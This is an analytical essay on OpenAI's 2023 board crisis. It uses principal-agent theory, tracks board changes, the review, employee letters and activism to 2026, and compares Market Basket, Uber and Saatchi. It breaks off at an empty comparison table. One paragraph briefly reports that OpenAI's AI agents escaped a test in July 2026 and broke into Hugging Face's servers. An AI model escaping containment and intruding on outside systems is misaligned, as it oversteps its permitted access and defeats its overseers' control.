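*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, offers one explanation for why people with the right to decide often fail to get their way. In their model, a principal and a subordinate must choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, and each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. A principal who learns this picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she is better off approving an informed subordinate's suggestion than choosing blindly, which gives the subordinate effective control.

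If the principal becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 20% and *e* is 90%, the subordinate effectively decides in 72% of cases, the principal decides in 20%, and neither knows enough to act in the remaining 8%. If the principal works harder and raises *E* to 60%, the subordinate's share falls to 36%.

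This describes OpenAI's board before November 2023 quite well. Directors who learned of the ChatGPT launch from Twitter could not overrule it. They raised their chance of being informed by collecting Sutskever's memo and talking to Murati, and then, for once, used their formal authority against the chief executive's wishes.

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an informed principal who chooses a project gets that project. The directors knew what they wanted and chose it, but it did not happen. The model is of little use when the principal's subordinates can all leave after she decides. It does help explain the weekend's bargaining, because the directors were again uninformed, this time about the question that decided the outcome. They had to judge whether OpenAI would survive without Altman, and the people who knew most about that were executives who wanted him back.

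In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that power inside companies comes from access to a critical resource as well as from ownership. Earlier theories had traced power mainly to ownership, because the owner of a machine can stop others from using it. The critical resource may be a machine, an idea or a person. Access gives someone no legal right over the resource, but it lets her learn to work with it and become valuable. Since nobody can force her to keep working, she can then threaten to withdraw her skill.

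Over several years, the nonprofit gave OpenAI's researchers access to the models and code it controlled, and they became some of the few people in the world who knew how to train such systems. They would still have that knowledge if the board locked them out of the building. Altman had similar access to investors, to Nadella and to the employees, many of whom he had helped recruit. He kept these relationships after the directors took away his title, and by Friday evening he was using them against the board.

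Microsoft fits both the older theory and the newer one. It owned the computers outright and had access to the models through the licence. The board still owned a great deal, but nearly everything it owned was worth much less without things that belonged to somebody else. The directors had authority over the company, but they could lose control of it without losing a vote, because its value depended on particular people choosing to work there with particular machines, and the directors could not make that choice for them.

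Rajan and Zingales's account also suggests that the board could have gained effective control by making sure that the resource did not depend on the person it might have to dismiss. For instance, it could have known several executives well enough that one of them would step in and win the staff's support. The directors thought Murati would do so.

### Choosing the new directors

By Tuesday the argument was mostly over who would sit on the next board. Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith for suggestions in a text thread. The names they discussed became public only when Musk's lawyers questioned Nadella in May 2026. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* takes its title from Scott's reaction to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors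 in AI.

The Microsoft executives liked several other candidates, including Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella proposed. Scott made a "not really serious" offer to join the board himself, and Nadella gave the message a thumbs-down. When Musk's lawyer asked why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

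That evening Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, which OpenAI later adopted. Smith thought Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was smart "but so mercurial" and too risky. Altman wrote "it's bullshit but i want to save this" and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof of how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella countered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both accounts are accurate. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates, none of whom joined the initial board. Summers did join, over Smith's objection. But Altman would not settle without checking that Microsoft could accept the new directors, so a board that wanted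 him back had to choose people Microsoft would accept. Microsoft could not appoint directors, but it had something close to a veto, which was much more power than OpenAI's founders had meant it to have.

The thread is also evidence that the old directors still had some bargaining power. Altman had wanted everyone who voted against him to leave, but he accepted a board that still included one of them and privately described it as a compromise.

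### The terms and the outside review

Under the settlement, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, Altman and Brockman returned without their seats, and the company agreed to an outside review of the events. According to *The New Yorker*, the departing directors made an investigation of the allegations against Altman a condition of leaving, and pressed for a new board independent enough to oversee it. Fortune described Taylor and Summers as more investor-friendly than the people they replaced. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

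Altman knew the new directors. He had talked to Summers before proposing him. McCauley testified that when Taylor had been a candidate for the board earlier, she had worried that he was too deferential to Altman. In one text to Nadella, Altman set out the three-person board with himself as chief executive and added, "then bret handles the investigation". Altman was thus helping to choose who would run the inquiry he faced. But Sutskever, who had written the accusations, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

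Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever and other former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the old board acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) noted that the inquiry appeared to be over and that Altman was back on the board. Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in November, joined the board at the same time, along with Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo.

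"Did not mandate removal" is a low standard for Altman to meet, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. The directors had claimed that they could not trust him, and had never claimed to have no choice. In its summary, OpenAI also attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". It criticised the directors for moving too fast, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, but did not say whether he had lied to them.

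OpenAI published no written report, so outsiders could not check how WilmerHale had reached its findings. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online digest of the *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the investigators did not at first contact some key figures, and that six people close to the inquiry alleged its design limited transparency. Ronan Farrow, one of the magazine's two reporters, says in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that people inside OpenAI felt the company had covered things up or deliberately avoided documenting them. Altman has said that directors who joined later received oral briefings on the findings, but someone involved disputes this.

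The review may have produced no written report because Musk had filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI a week before the announcement, and his lawyers would have asked for anything in writing. Lawyers often report orally for this reason. But the departing directors had wanted the review because they could not persuade people of their case during the crisis, and findings that nobody outside the board could examine did not help them make that case afterwards.

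### What the directors got for their seats

The directors kept Altman off the board for 107 days, from 22 November to 8 March. They avoided a board made up entirely of his first choices, and they obtained an official finding that they had been entitled to dismiss him. These gains were modest, since the directors had set out to remove him from the company, but they were considerably more than he had first offered.

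They also left the board's legal powers intact. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo could have dismissed Altman the following week under the same rules. They might have had more success because they had better relations with investors and staff than the previous board, but they had also just seen how much damage dismissing him could do.

D'Angelo's seat has been the most lasting part of the bargain. He was still a director in May 2026, on a board of eight that included Altman. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

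## Whether the signatures show loyalty, self-interest or fear for the company

Anyone designing a board for another AI developer needs to know why 747 people signed the staff letter, because each motive calls for a different remedy. If employees signed out of attachment to Altman, a board could probably dismiss a less popular chief executive without much trouble. If they were protecting their equity, every developer that pays its staff in shares has the same weakness. If they were afraid of losing the company and its work, a board needs a successor whom the staff will follow and a plan for the first week. They may also have been angry at an unexplained decision, with peer pressure bringing in the doubters. If so, a good explanation on the Friday the board dismissed Altman might have been enough.

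### Why the count settles so little

In 2024 Taylor cited the size of the majority, 97%, as an answer to Toner. That figure doesn't help us choose between the four explanations, because each would lead us to expect a letter signed by nearly everyone. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second.

Suppose a reader initially gives each of the four explanations a 25% chance of being the main reason people signed. She then estimates how often each would lead such a large share of staff to sign. She gives peer pressure a slightly higher estimate than the others because it is good at getting the last few holdouts to sign. All the numbers are illustrative.

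| Main reason for signing | Before the letter | Chance of such a letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to Altman | 25% | 60% | 23.5% |
| Protecting equity | 25% | 60% | 23.5% |
| Fear for the company and its work | 25% | 65% | 25.5% |
| Anger, joined under peer pressure | 25% | 70% | 27.5% |

To get the last column, she multiplies the two numbers before it and divides the product by the sum of the products for all four rows, which is 63.75%. For attachment, that is 15% divided by 63.75%, or 23.5%. No explanation's probability changes by more than 2.5 percentage points. The letter is strong evidence that employees were willing to be seen demanding the directors' resignation, but almost no evidence about why.

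The table presents the four motives as competing explanations, although most signers probably had more than one. Each motive still suggests different later behaviour. Someone devoted to Altman should stay with him and speak well of him. Someone who signed for the money should avoid damaging OpenAI while still holding units. An employee who feared for the work might help Altman return but keep criticising him, and one who signed under pressure might become critical once the pressure had gone.

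Murati is the clearest case. She reportedly signed first but later stood by her complaints about Altman under oath. If a signer had a 5% chance of doing both when her main motive was attachment to Altman, and a 50% chance under each of the other three explanations, the probability that attachment was Murati's main motive would fall from 25% to about 3%. The other three explanations would rise from 25% to about 32% each.

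Her testimony nearly rules out one explanation but doesn't help distinguish between the others. She and Sutskever both say they acted to save the company, but they had an obvious reason to prefer this motive to a less flattering one. They had also worked more closely with Altman than almost anyone, so an engineer who mainly saw him at staff meetings could easily have been fonder of him than they were.

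### The senior signers leave

Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded his own AI company. Schulman left for Anthropic in August. On 25 September Murati announced that she was leaving, as did McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained by then, and that one of them, Brockman, was on sabbatical. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about OpenAI's management, notes that Lightcap was out by August 2026.

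Murati, Sutskever, Schulman and Lightcap, four of the most senior people to sign the letter, had all left within three years. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 747 signers have left. The closest figure is an estimate by Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, that half of the company's AI safety staff left within several months in 2024. He was a critic of the company, and his estimate covers only safety staff.

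Departures are weak evidence about what people felt in November 2023. Altman called Murati's exit and the two others that day amicable and uncoordinated. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman described Schulman as "a great friend to all of us" when Schulman left, though some people on social media wondered whether Altman was the reason so many were leaving. Well-known researchers could also raise large sums on their own. Sutskever's new company had recently raised $1 billion, or $100 million per employee according to Hetzner.

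Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 from Thinking Machines, the start-up that Murati had founded. Murati had reportedly told her staff that Thinking Machines had ended Zoph's employment, so the return is not necessarily a sign of affection for Altman.

The exits count against the strongest version of the loyalty explanation, that staff would have followed Altman anywhere. In November 2023 employees said they might follow him to a company that many of them did not want to join, but less than a year later several of their most senior colleagues chose to work elsewhere while he was still in charge. Still, someone who was loyal during the crisis could have wanted a different job ten months later.

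### Twelve former employees and one who did not sign

In April 2025, 12 former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to let them be heard. In their brief, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that most of them had worked on AI safety or policy.

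One of the 12, Todor Markov, added his own declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov had come to see OpenAI's Charter as a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

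Markov, at least, was not protecting his units in 2025. His declaration is less useful for judging whether employees were hiding their distrust of Altman in 2023, because the lie he described concerned agreements that became public six months after the letter. He may have trusted Altman until then. Other later criticism has the same limitation, since staff learned a great deal after November 2023. Twelve people is also a very small group compared with the 747 signers, and it is unclear how many of the 12 signed the letter.

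Others went public without a lawsuit. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reports that in June 2024 current and former employees of the two companies published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI. This shows that some employees were willing to criticise their own companies within seven months of Altman's return. The letter is weak evidence about Altman himself, because the complaint covered two companies.

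Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, refused to sign the staff letter. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI later dismissed him, by his own account after he had warned the board about weak cybersecurity. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi gives one possible reading of the dismissal as retaliation for insufficient loyalty to Altman. This is only Aschenbrenner's side, and other things happened between the letter and his dismissal. If he is right, employees who signed because they feared being among the few who didn't had judged the risk correctly.

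Fear for the company was probably the main motive of the senior signers whose views are on record, and their names helped persuade everyone else to sign. Motives among the rest were more mixed. The three researchers who resigned on the Friday gave up their jobs before anyone was talking about the company's collapse, which fits attachment to Altman or anger at the board better than fear. Nearly everyone also had a financial reason to agree with their colleagues. Peer pressure very likely accounts for many of the last hundred names, but nothing the signers have done since allows even a rough estimate of how many.

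### A staff six times as large

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in early 2026, up from roughly 770 at the time of the letter. Even if all 747 signers had stayed, they would have made up 17% of the workforce, and many had left. Employees' actions in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of why people signed the letter in 2023.

The crisis is better evidence on whether employees can check an AI company's leaders when its board cannot. Staff used their power in 2023 to get the chief executive reinstated after the board fired him, and some of them tried to use it against the company's president in 2026.

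### The dispute over Brockman's donations

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums). It backs candidates who favour the AI industry and has campaigned against some who want stricter regulation. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

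In May 2026 employees confronted Chris Lehane, who by then ran OpenAI's global affairs, because they wanted the company to explain its relationship with the super PAC. One of them described the meeting as tense. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, now the chief strategy officer, showed staff a blog post on the subject. OpenAI published the post the same day, and it read, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

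Lovely's title credits the employees, and the order of events supports this. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, attributed Brockman's change of mind to pressure from inside and outside the company. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, puts more weight on outside pressure, because the public had turned against AI and data centres and the super PAC had become an embarrassment to anyone associated with it.

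The second donation was already late when the staff met Lehane in May, which complicates the employees' case. In February the super PAC had said that the money would arrive by the end of March. Brockman may have been having doubts before the meeting, or employees may have been complaining to him earlier. The staff probably helped turn a delay into a decision, which is a smaller effect than forcing him to back down.

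How much the employees learned from the statement they had won is also uncertain. Two technical staff, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, publicly welcomed it. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with the super PAC, wrote in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work and later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and the super PAC both deny that OpenAI ever paid for any of it, and Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's money. The statement left out that Lehane had been one of the people who advised on setting up the super PAC.

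Employees were in much the same position as the outside directors before November 2023. They could object to what they knew about, but they depended on the company's leaders to tell them the rest.

Employees also complained about OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer reports this sequence but does not claim that the complaints caused the change. OpenAI also had to consider lawmakers and the public, so the staff were at most one influence among several.

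### Employees fund the other side

Some employees went further and funded the opposition. By July, seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules for AI developers. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that $200,000 of this came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. Without rules that hold companies accountable, Cerón Uribe said to WIRED, four years of research on safety might go to waste.

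The Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of the nearly $76 million raised by Leading the Future, on the opposing side. Employees also gave heavily to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and to groups supporting his campaign. Brockman's super PAC spent about $8.2 million against Bores, who narrowly lost. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had sided with the politics of a direct competitor.

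Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, saw the donations as a sign that OpenAI's employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". That seems fair for the seven donors, but they are less than 0.2% of the company's 4,500 employees, so it is harder to say the same of the rest. Donating is also an unusually safe way to oppose an employer in California, where the law protects employees' political activity. Employees who share company information with outsiders have much less protection.

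### Three dismissals in the autumn

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

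OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

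The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she reported accidentally opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

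In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. Both sides agree that Wang opened the email and that the other two talked extensively to outsiders. They disagree about whether OpenAI's rules allowed this, and the researchers concede that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. Nobody outside the company can tell from the public evidence who is right, and OpenAI may have other evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential material or the researchers' private affairs.

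The researchers worry most that their former colleagues no longer know which contacts with outsiders are allowed. That uncertainty doesn't depend on whose account is correct. An employee who hears that three people lost their jobs over such contacts, but not which contacts broke which rule, has good reason to avoid them all.

An earlier case left similar doubts. In February 2026 the radio station KFGO summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed its plans for adult content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". A researcher who objected to advertising in ChatGPT resigned the same week. Neither departure is known to have changed the company's plans.

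### An unexplained dismissal without a revolt

In both the October dismissals and Altman's, OpenAI accused people of breaking trust, gave no public example and left staff to guess what had happened. The three researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," the sentence hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023. Wang warned that others would be next unless employees took a stand.

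Forlini reported continuing controversy inside the company, but there is no public sign that hundreds of employees threatened to leave. This is weak evidence against the idea that anger at an unexplained decision was enough by itself to produce the 2023 letter. It is weak because three researchers matter less to a company than its chief executive, none of the three had worked at OpenAI in November 2023, and most of the staff had changed since then. The 2023 dismissal also threatened a share sale and the company's future, and several executives wanted it reversed.

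Employees have done better in 2026 when what they wanted required little sacrifice from their leaders. Publishing a blog post and changing sides on a state bill were both easy to do. Brockman's second donation was a large sum, but he kept the money, and the controversy did not reduce his power at OpenAI. By August he was running the company's day-to-day operations, according to Parekh. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that month that her time there was coming to an end. The staff have had no comparable success in influencing who works at the company or who may talk to outsiders about its models.

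Employees can still act in large numbers when their leaders agree with them. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development if necessary. It had 1,171 signatures, 394 of them from OpenAI by the researchers' count. The signers included Pachocki, who had resigned over Altman's dismissal in 2023 and was now OpenAI's chief scientist. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the company also publicly backed the idea. Fewer than one in ten employees signed, even though their leaders' support meant that signing took little courage.

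A revolt against Altman or Brockman would be much harder to organise than the one in 2023, when executives signed near the top of the staff letter and Microsoft was offering everyone a job. Employees who opposed their own leaders would have to start without either advantage, and the company can replace a few dozen people more easily than it could three years ago. They would probably need someone like Pachocki to sign first.

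## Other companies whose staff resisted the removal of a leader

The New England supermarket chain Market Basket has twice dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas as chief executive. In 2014 staff and customers brought business almost to a halt until he returned. In 2025 a different board dismissed him again, and he has not come back. The two dismissals allow an unusually close comparison because the man, the stores and many of the staff were the same both times. Most of the detail comes from *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, by Laster (2026), the Delaware judge who heard the second dispute.

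### Market Basket in 2014

In 2008 Demoulas became head of a company that two branches of his family shared and fought over. He ran the stores very well and saw little need for a board. "There's only one boss in the company," he told the directors in 2012. In June 2014 a relative who usually voted with him sided with his cousins, giving them a narrow majority of the shares. They replaced two directors, and the new board dismissed him for failing to give it information, appear before it or meet its members. He later admitted he had not provided what the directors asked for. In 2023 OpenAI's directors made a similar complaint about Altman.

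Some senior managers at Market Basket resigned. Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh produce, according to Boston 25 News, and many suppliers stopped filling orders. Some customers stayed away in sympathy and others because the shelves were empty. By the end of July, the chain, which had 25,000 employees, was doing very little business, according to GBH's *Grocery chain workers want their CEO back* (2014). A week later, the company's new co-chief executives ordered store directors to assure workers that they had not been laid off, but one of the two also told the directors to cut hours (GBH's *Market Basket protesters optimistic even without paychecks* (2014)). The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy.

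Staff can revolt even when no other company has offered to hire them all, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's employees. Warehouse workers who walked out had no such offer and lost weeks of wages, a much greater sacrifice than OpenAI's employees made by signing a letter.

A staff revolt may need organisers. Demoulas says he had nothing to do with the walkout, but Laster did not believe him. Before the dismissal, Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Demoulas probably helped the walkout, but that doesn't make the support for him fake, since no lieutenant could order shoppers to go to another supermarket.

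The revolt ended in August, when Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out the cousins for $1.6 billion, all of it borrowed, and he went back to work. The cousins never had to concede that he should have given the board its information. OpenAI's directors could not sell in the same way, because a charity has no shares, so they could only give up their seats.

### How the second board prepared

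After the buyout, Demoulas owned about 28% of the company and each sister about 20%, with the rest in a trust for the siblings' children, so the three sisters could outvote him whenever they agreed. They felt shut out. In 2020 one of them, Glorianne, sent him a handwritten list of modest requests, such as an invitation to the employee bonus meetings, and he ignored it.

The sisters added three independent directors. The investor Steve Collins joined in 2019, the corporate lawyer Jay Hachigian in 2021, and Michael Keyes, who works in real estate, in October 2023. The three then held a majority of the five-member board for 19 months before moving against Demoulas.

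In August 2024 Demoulas received a written list of five items. He was to supply budgets, bring capital projects above $10 million to the board before committing to them, and let other executives present at board meetings. The company was not to celebrate the 2014 walkout, and he was to help find a successor other than his children. Five days after he received the list, a media campaign celebrating the walkout began. By Hachigian's account, Demoulas agreed in May 2025 that he had complied with none of the five.

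Beyond its use in persuading him, the list gave the directors dated requests that they could describe in public without exposing any informant. OpenAI's directors had a memo based largely on Murati's screenshots, so they could safely publish much less.

By January 2025 the three were planning for a dismissal. Hachigian asked Stephen Bebis, a friend of one of the sisters, whether he would serve as interim chief executive if needed. Hachigian and Collins also asked a recently retired executive whether the staff would walk out again, and the executive doubted it. As far as the testimony shows, nobody on OpenAI's board asked anyone whether OpenAI's staff would walk out.

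In April two people told the directors that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. Demoulas had also paid the employees a $15 million bonus to thank them for 2014 without asking the board. The directors hired a law firm and three public relations firms and began drafting suspension letters and press statements. They then formed an executive committee that excluded the fourth remaining director, Bill Shea, because they expected him to tell Demoulas whatever he heard.

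On 28 May 2025 the board suspended Demoulas with pay, along with his two children, his brother-in-law and his lieutenants. In a statement that day, it accused him of planning a work stoppage, refusing basic oversight and claiming a right to hand the company to his children (Market Basket, 2025). Ocean State Media's *Market Basket CEO on Paid Leave Over Allegedly Plotting Work Stoppage* reports that the board also promised that wages, benefits and profit-sharing would not be immediately affected. OpenAI employees with units to sell received no similar assurance on 17 November 2023.

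### The walkout that did not come

Demoulas fought back, and his spokeswoman's firm set up a website that posted contact details for the directors and the sisters, who then received death threats. The campaign also promoted a newspaper op-ed that called for a customer boycott. Two suspended lieutenants were barred from all company properties but visited more than 25 of them to rally staff, until the company got an injunction.

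The stores stayed open. Employees at headquarters quarreled over who now reported to whom, according to The Boston Globe's *What's happening inside Market Basket?*, but most of the senior managers running operations had stayed. One worker told CBS News, "I have to support myself". Justin Prince, who had lost his part-time shifts in the 2014 dispute, asked how people who could barely afford to live were supposed to strike (Concord Monitor (2025)). These are only two workers, but their comments suggest that many of the staff knew what workers had lost in the first walkout, which the directors could not have arranged.

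In early September, the directors' law firm reported that Demoulas had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for another walkout. The firm was working for the directors and later represented them in court, so its report was not independent, but Demoulas and his lawyers never disputed its conclusions. After mediation failed, the directors dismissed him on 9 September, 104 days after suspending him, and made the chief financial officer, Don Mulligan, interim chief executive.

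On 20 April 2026 Laster upheld the dismissal. Demoulas had to prove his claim that the three directors were acting for his sisters and not for the company. Laster found that he had not, and applied the business judgment rule, under which a court leaves a decision alone if directors made it in good faith, with due care and without a conflict of interest. Laster accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and wrote that "only time will tell" whether the directors had chosen well. The company was performing well without him. Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026) reports that within a week it had named a new president, Chuck Casassa, who started there as a teenage bagger in 1976. Demoulas has decided not to appeal.

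Part of the ruling is directly relevant to how OpenAI's directors removed Altman. In several older cases, Delaware judges had overturned dismissals because the other directors hid their plans from a chief executive who might have used his own powers to stop them. In 2016 the state's chief justice, Leo Strine, wrote that his court was reluctant to encourage "Pearl Harbor-like plans" by factions of a board. Laster thinks the older cases were wrong and that today's rule is narrower, barring directors from deceiving one another and requiring honest notice of special meetings. OpenAI, Inc. was also a Delaware corporation, and four of its directors kept their plan from the other two. Altman never sued them over it, and he got his job back sooner than a court could have ordered.

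### What changed between the two dismissals

Preparation may explain the second board's success. It had a replacement in mind, stated its reasons on the first day and removed the likely organisers of a revolt before it began. It also put an insider in charge, whereas the 2014 board had brought in two outsiders, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch, as OpenAI's directors did with Shear.

The Market Basket directors checked their claims no better than the claims in Sutskever's memo had been checked. Hachigian admitted that he had not tried to verify the rumours of a walkout. One of the two sources was Demoulas's nephew, whose mother wanted Demoulas constrained and had wanted her son at the top of the list to succeed him. Keyes told a reporter that Demoulas was said to have threatened to "burn it all down", and conceded at trial that he did not know who had told him this. The difference was that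 the directors had also sat through the meetings where Demoulas refused their requests, so they could defend the dismissal without the rumours.

A buyout would also have been far more expensive. In 2024 Collins valued the company at $4.8 billion or more, which would put the sisters' 61% at about $2.9 billion, and they showed no sign of wanting to sell. The retired executive had doubted that a walkout would succeed before the directors had done much to prepare. The directors prepared as they did because they remembered 2014, so the second dismissal is not an independent test of how a board would handle its first revolt, when it would not know which lieutenants to suspend.

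OpenAI's directors could hardly have copied that last step. Market Basket could lose a few executives and still sell groceries because other managers with decades of experience stepped in. At OpenAI, the people most likely to organise for Altman included the president and the chief operating officer, and the directors had nobody else ready to run the company.

### Uber's petition

Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017 after five shareholders demanded it (Jenkins, 2017, *‘Nobody Cares About Uber More’*). The five held about 40% of the votes, according to *The New York Times*. Kalanick might have resisted, since he and his allies also held a large block.

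Uber employees then asked the board to bring Travis Kalanick back "in an operational role". The organisers collected more than 1,100 names in under 12 hours, according to the letter reproduced in BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*. That is about 92 names an hour, slightly faster than the 74 an hour at OpenAI. But Uber was much bigger, and the signers were nearly 10% of its staff (Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*), compared with more than 90% at OpenAI. The board did not reinstate him, and in August it hired Dara Khosrowshahi from Expedia.

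Uber's staff gave their opinion in their letter but, in the passages reporters quoted, did not threaten to resign. No rival had offered to hire all of them. They were also arguing against well-known reasons for the removal, after months of news about sexual harassment and a brutal workplace had led customers to leave. *Uber Customers Who Quit Over Bad Publicity Will Likely Return* (Fu and Jenkins, 2017) describes a poll in which nearly 30% of customers who had recently quit said Kalanick's removal would make them most likely to come back. Lower prices were chosen by 35%, so the title overstates the finding. Still, removing Kalanick gave Uber a chance to win customers back, whereas removing Demoulas in 2014 had driven his company's customers away.

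When only a tenth of the staff have signed a petition, the rest also have no reason to worry about being left off it. It is unknown whether the petition would have kept growing, because the investors who had forced Kalanick out did not waver long enough for that to become clear.

### Leaving instead of bargaining

In December 1994, shareholders led by the Chicago fund manager David Herro forced the board of the British advertising group Saatchi & Saatchi to remove Maurice Saatchi as chairman, after years of poor results and quarrels over spending. Saatchi turned down a lesser post and left in January 1995. Three of the agency's most senior executives, Jeremy Sinclair, Bill Muirhead and David Kershaw, followed him, and together they founded a rival, M&C Saatchi. British Airways, one of the old agency's best-known clients, moved its account to them within months. Kevin Goldman tells the story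 in *Conflicting Accounts* (1997).

The shareholders succeeded in keeping Saatchi out, but the company lost some of its best people and most famous clients, and it soon changed its name to Cordiant. Most of an advertising agency's value lies in people and clients who can leave, and OpenAI depended on its researchers in a similar way. If its directors had held out, Microsoft would have taken on the staff who left, as M&C Saatchi did. Herro's group could accept such a loss because it was their own money, but OpenAI's directors were responsible for a charity's mission.

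Barret Zoph's return to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026 may be a small case of the same kind. OpenAI announced it within about an hour of Murati's statement that Thinking Machines had parted with Zoph, its chief technology officer. The two companies' accounts of why he left conflict, and none of the evidence is sworn. The episode is also weak evidence about boards, because Zoph was a subordinate removed by the chief executive. It does show that an AI researcher can find another employer faster than any Market Basket driver could have.

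### The cases side by side

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Market Basket, 2014 | Market Basket, 2025 | Uber, 2017 | Saatchi & Saatchi, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
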